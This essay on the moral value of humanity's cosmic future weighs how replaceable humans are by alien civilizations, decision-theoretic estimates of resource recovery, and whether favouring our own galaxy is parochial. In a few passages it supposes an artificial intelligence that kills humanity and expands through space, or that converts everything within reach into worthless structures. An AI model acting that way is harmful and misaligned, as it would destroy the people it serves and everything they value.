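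In the last row, the neighbors would do so much better than us that our presence would make the outcome worse. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* includes this among the bad futures that human survival makes more likely. Humans might wipe out an alien civilization whose biology would have let it produce more value than humans ever could. Humans might also enslave aliens or be enslaved by them, and European colonialism is some precedent for this.

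The formula is too simple if the chance of arrival depends on who is coming. Suppose half the possible neighbors spread fast and create nothing of value, so q is 0.9 and r is 0. The other half seldom spread but create as much value as we would, so q is 0.1 and r is 1. The average of q times r is then 0.05, so our future is worth 0.95V. Multiplying the average q by the average r, which are both 0.5, would give only 0.75V. If competition favors neighbors who care only about spreading, we are harder to replace than the separate averages imply.

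People who value untouched worlds would object to counting an empty galaxy as worth zero. If it is worth U, we have to subtract another (1 − q)U, because there is a 1 − q chance that nobody else would fill the galaxy, and in that case filling it ourselves would destroy that value.

### The debate over how replaceable we are

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because killing everyone also destroys the human future. But if good neighbors would use what we left behind, most of that future's value would still come about.

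People deciding where to spend money and effort have argued about this question for years on the Effective Altruism Forum. In March 2025, the forum held a debate week on whether to focus on preventing extinction or on improving the future if we survive. Tremlett (2025) invited users to join a written discussion with MacAskill and others in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*.

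That year, Maxime Riché also tried to estimate q. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, his best guess was that if our civilization never existed, other spacefaring civilizations would take 84 percent of the resources our descendants could have taken. His conservative estimate was 64 percent, which comes from an earlier model by Lukas Finnveden. In that model, our descendants would get about 5 percent of the reachable universe, and 36 percent of that share would go unused without them.

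These figures depend on a disputed theory of how to make decisions, and they are not the chance that aliens will reach the Milky Way. Under causal decision theory, we count only what our actions cause, while under evidential decision theory we also count what they are evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us far out of reach, our choices are very strong evidence of theirs.

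A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded:

1. In the empty universe, there is one copy of us. Its descendants could take 100 galaxies, which would otherwise stay empty.
2. In the crowded universe, there are ten copies of us. The descendants of each could take only 20 galaxies before meeting neighbors, and the neighbors would take those 20 if our descendants didn't.

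Someone who counts only what one copy causes compares 100 galaxies in the empty universe with 20 in the crowded one, so others would recover 20 out of 120, or about 17 percent. With the same assumptions about the aliens, someone who counts all the copies compares 100 galaxies with 200, so others would recover 200 out of 300, or 67 percent.

Riché himself found that the claim is mostly wrong under purely causal assumptions. He also noted that, if we count our copies, greater uncertainty about how common civilizations are raises the estimate, because any appreciable chance of a crowded universe adds a great many copies to the expected total. The 84 percent figure should therefore persuade only people who already accept this way of counting.

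Two of Riché's other considerations don't depend on our copies. Earth should remain habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and reach the stars instead. Even in an otherwise empty universe, our extinction might then cause only a delay. But resources such as starlight would run down in the meantime, leaving less for whoever came later.

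### Would the neighbors do as well?

Aliens might take nearly everything we would have taken and create much less value with it. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché gives reasons for expecting r to be close to 1. He starts from the mediocrity principle that, if nothing distinguishes us from other civilizations, we should expect our future and theirs to be about equally valuable.

Riché then argues that the civilizations that end up with the most space must have won a series of races. Life based on carbon and water probably gets there before other chemistries. Planets that stay habitable for billions of years have an advantage, as do large-brained, social, land-dwelling predators. Later, regions compete, then countries, then companies. On Earth, he suggests, between ten and 10,000 people might end up largely determining what our spacefaring descendants are like.

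Riché presents only the case for similarity. The races he describes select for the ability to win, which isn't the same as concern for anyone's welfare. The winners might have similar technology and ambition but very different ideas about which lives are worth creating. If the races made their values similar too, r would be close to 1, but those values could all be bad.

Forum participants also disagreed about the nature of ethics. If there are moral truths that any intelligent species can discover, aliens are as likely to find them as we are. If good means what people would approve of after careful thought, our own descendants are more likely to bring it about. Someone unsure which view is right should expect r to be somewhat below 1, unless there is reason to think aliens would be better than us at finding moral truths.

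If we take Riché's best guess for q and set r at 0.9, our survival is worth 0.24V. This discount applies to whether we survive, not to what we do if we survive. Even if others would certainly do as well in our place, so that our survival added nothing, doubling the value of our own future would make the galaxy worth V more if we survive. Replaceability therefore weakens the case for making sure that humans fill the galaxy, but not the case for making sure that whoever fills it from here does it well.

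### An empty galaxy and an occupied one

Replaceability also assumes that aliens could still settle the stars around us. The post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* points out that this depends on how humanity ends. If a pandemic killed us, those stars would still be available, but an artificial intelligence that killed us and spread through space would probably keep them for itself.

One commenter used Finnveden's model to compare our extinction with a replicator that fills the space with nothing of value and keeps everyone else out. If aliens would take about 70 percent of what we could have taken and use it as well as we would, our extinction would lose 30 percent of the value we could have created. The replicator would lose all of it, so preventing the replicator is about three times as important. If the aliens' use were worth half as much as ours, extinction would lose 65 percent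 and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The comparison also assumes that whoever takes a place first can hold it.

Someone who thinks that humans are almost completely replaceable has a strong reason to stop a worthless expansionist from leaving Earth. If q is 0.9 and r is 1, our survival adds only 0.1V. But even if humanity is about to die out, keeping such a machine from launching saves 0.9V, because it leaves the galaxy to the neighbors.

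Another commenter doubted that we can predict so confidently what an artificial intelligence would do after a catastrophe, since it might never expand or might trade with the aliens it met. A third applied evidential reasoning even to aliens whose values differ from ours. They argued that if we avoid creating machines that would take those aliens' space, our choice is some evidence that civilizations elsewhere are showing the same restraint toward beings whose values we share.

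### Is it wrong to favor one's own?

Even if this galaxy is large enough to matter and hard to replace, we might care about it for a bad reason, namely that it is ours. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that no one's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Peter Singer applied similar reasoning to species, arguing that if two animals suffer equally, it is prejudice to care less about one because it isn't human. Being born in a particular galaxy seems an even weaker reason for special treatment. An impartial person who could save either this galaxy or two others just as good would save the two.

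But most people don't think all special concern is prejudice. Parents look after their own children first, and we would think less of a father who did so only because he had calculated that it was most efficient. Speakers of a small language may want it to survive even if everyone could manage in English. They value that particular language, with its songs and jokes, and another would not replace it. People can value humanity's history in the same way, without thinking it is the best in the universe.

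The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty to human beings. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who come to understand us well and conclude that the universe would be better without us. If someone accepted their reasoning and helped them, Williams thought we could fairly ask that person which side they were on.

His example makes loyalty seem reasonable when somebody wants to get rid of us, but it doesn't show how much harm we may do to others out of loyalty. A parent may buy shoes for her own child before a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle her to push the stranger's child out of a lifeboat to make room. Humans might likewise be entitled to spend most of their effort on their own galaxy, as the inhabitants of Andromeda would be on theirs. It would be much harder to justify overrunning Andromeda to keep the Milky Way safe.

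It is also unclear whether partiality favors preserving the galaxy. Nobody has a relationship with a star 70,000 light-years away. We are attached to people, to Earth, and perhaps to our descendants, who might want to dismantle the stars. Even a runaway replicator would have a claim on its builders' partiality if Tipler was right to call such machines their heirs. Someone who wants the stars left alone therefore needs another reason, such as their beauty or the species that might still evolve around them.

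### Strange minds and worthless ones

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of artificial intelligence, think that very strange minds can matter fully, but that not everything that spreads through space and pursues a goal creates something of value. Someone might argue that if caring about only human minds is parochial, objecting to a replicating mind might be too, and so we should welcome whatever comes. Soares and Yudkowsky think this takes open-mindedness too far.

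Soares calls his view cosmopolitan. He would be delighted to meet friendly aliens with bodies, pleasures and customs nothing like ours. He would even be kind to intelligent ants that wanted to lay eggs in human corpses, as long as somebody could stop them from doing it. But if the ants were about to destroy a weaker species, respect for their point of view would not make him care less about the victims. Cosmopolitanism in this sense means caring about other beings, which doesn't require approving of all their goals.

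He expects many replicators to fall on the wrong side of this line. He thinks a badly designed artificial intelligence would, by default, turn everything within reach into tiny, pointless structures. He is less sure about aliens. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species have feelings at one to two or one to three, though he thinks we might value even an unfeeling species for its culture and history. He says these are guesses.

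Soares agrees that this standard comes from human brains, but he points out that where a value comes from doesn't determine whom it covers. A citizen can reject nationalism, and a human can care about nonhuman beings whether or not those beings care about us. Yudkowsky has proposed judging outcomes by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. After those changes, people might value minds that now repel them.

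The reply rebuts the claim that human values are selfish, but they still aren't neutral. Soares wants the future to include a fair share of distinctively human kinds of fun. If our descendants had three times as much space as their neighbors, he wouldn't give up a third of it to make the shares equal, because he expects humans to produce more of what matters there. That expectation amounts to a claim that r is well below 1, and a fully impartial judge would want evidence for it.

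It would be parochial to object to a galaxy of flourishing minds only because they weren't human. But we might also object to a replicator because nobody in it feels anything, or because it makes its copies miserable. Those objections aren't parochial, since they would apply equally to a machine that came from Earth and spoke our language.

### If most galaxies are lifeless

Protecting your own village is less parochial if a flood has destroyed every other one, because everyone then has more reason to protect it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) considers the possibility that we are the only intelligent beings in the galaxy, and perhaps in the whole Virgo Supercluster. If so, our choices could determine whether billions of stars are inhabited for billions of years. The piece discusses the writer Holden Karnofsky, who calls this situation "wild" but draws no moral from it except to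 take the stakes seriously. It also cites Phil Torres, who has criticized judging present-day problems by their effect on such a distant future.

On an additive view, rarity has no direct effect on this galaxy's value. V is the same whether there are a billion living galaxies or one, so losing the last is no worse than losing any other equally good one. Rarity can make an enormous difference to someone who values variety or thinks each additional galaxy adds less value. By the √n rule, a good galaxy is worth 2,000 times as much when it is the only one as when there are a million others.

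The galaxy also has to be good, or able to become good, because a rare thing can be worthless. The other galaxies have to be lifeless in the ordinary sense. If replicators have filled them with happy, varied minds, life is plentiful, and the Milky Way is rare only because new species can still evolve here. That would matter a great deal to Rolston but very little to a hedonist.

Even on an additive view, rarity can matter indirectly, because it affects how replaceable we are. Other galaxies might be lifeless because life almost never starts, in which case q is low and hardly anyone could take our place, or because unfeeling machines have filled them, in which case q may be high but r is zero. Either way, qr is close to zero and our future here keeps nearly its full value. But if machines have filled other galaxies, they may also be on their way here. If there is an even chance that they will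 arrive early and take everything whatever we do, our expected future is worth half as much. That would be a reason to invest in defense if it could work, and to put less weight on plans that need billions of years.

On an additive view, someone who could protect only this galaxy would not need to know how many others were lost, because those losses are the same whichever option they choose. They should ask what they can save here and what they would have to give up to save it. Protecting this galaxy would be no more parochial than a doctor treating patients in the only town they can reach during an epidemic.

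The answer changes if protecting this galaxy affects others. If a destructive expansionist's probes could cross to other galaxies, stopping it before it leaves Earth would protect far more than the Milky Way. But if the only way to keep this galaxy safe were to send out guards that closed off a hundred surrounding galaxies that contain life, an impartial person would have to give this galaxy up.
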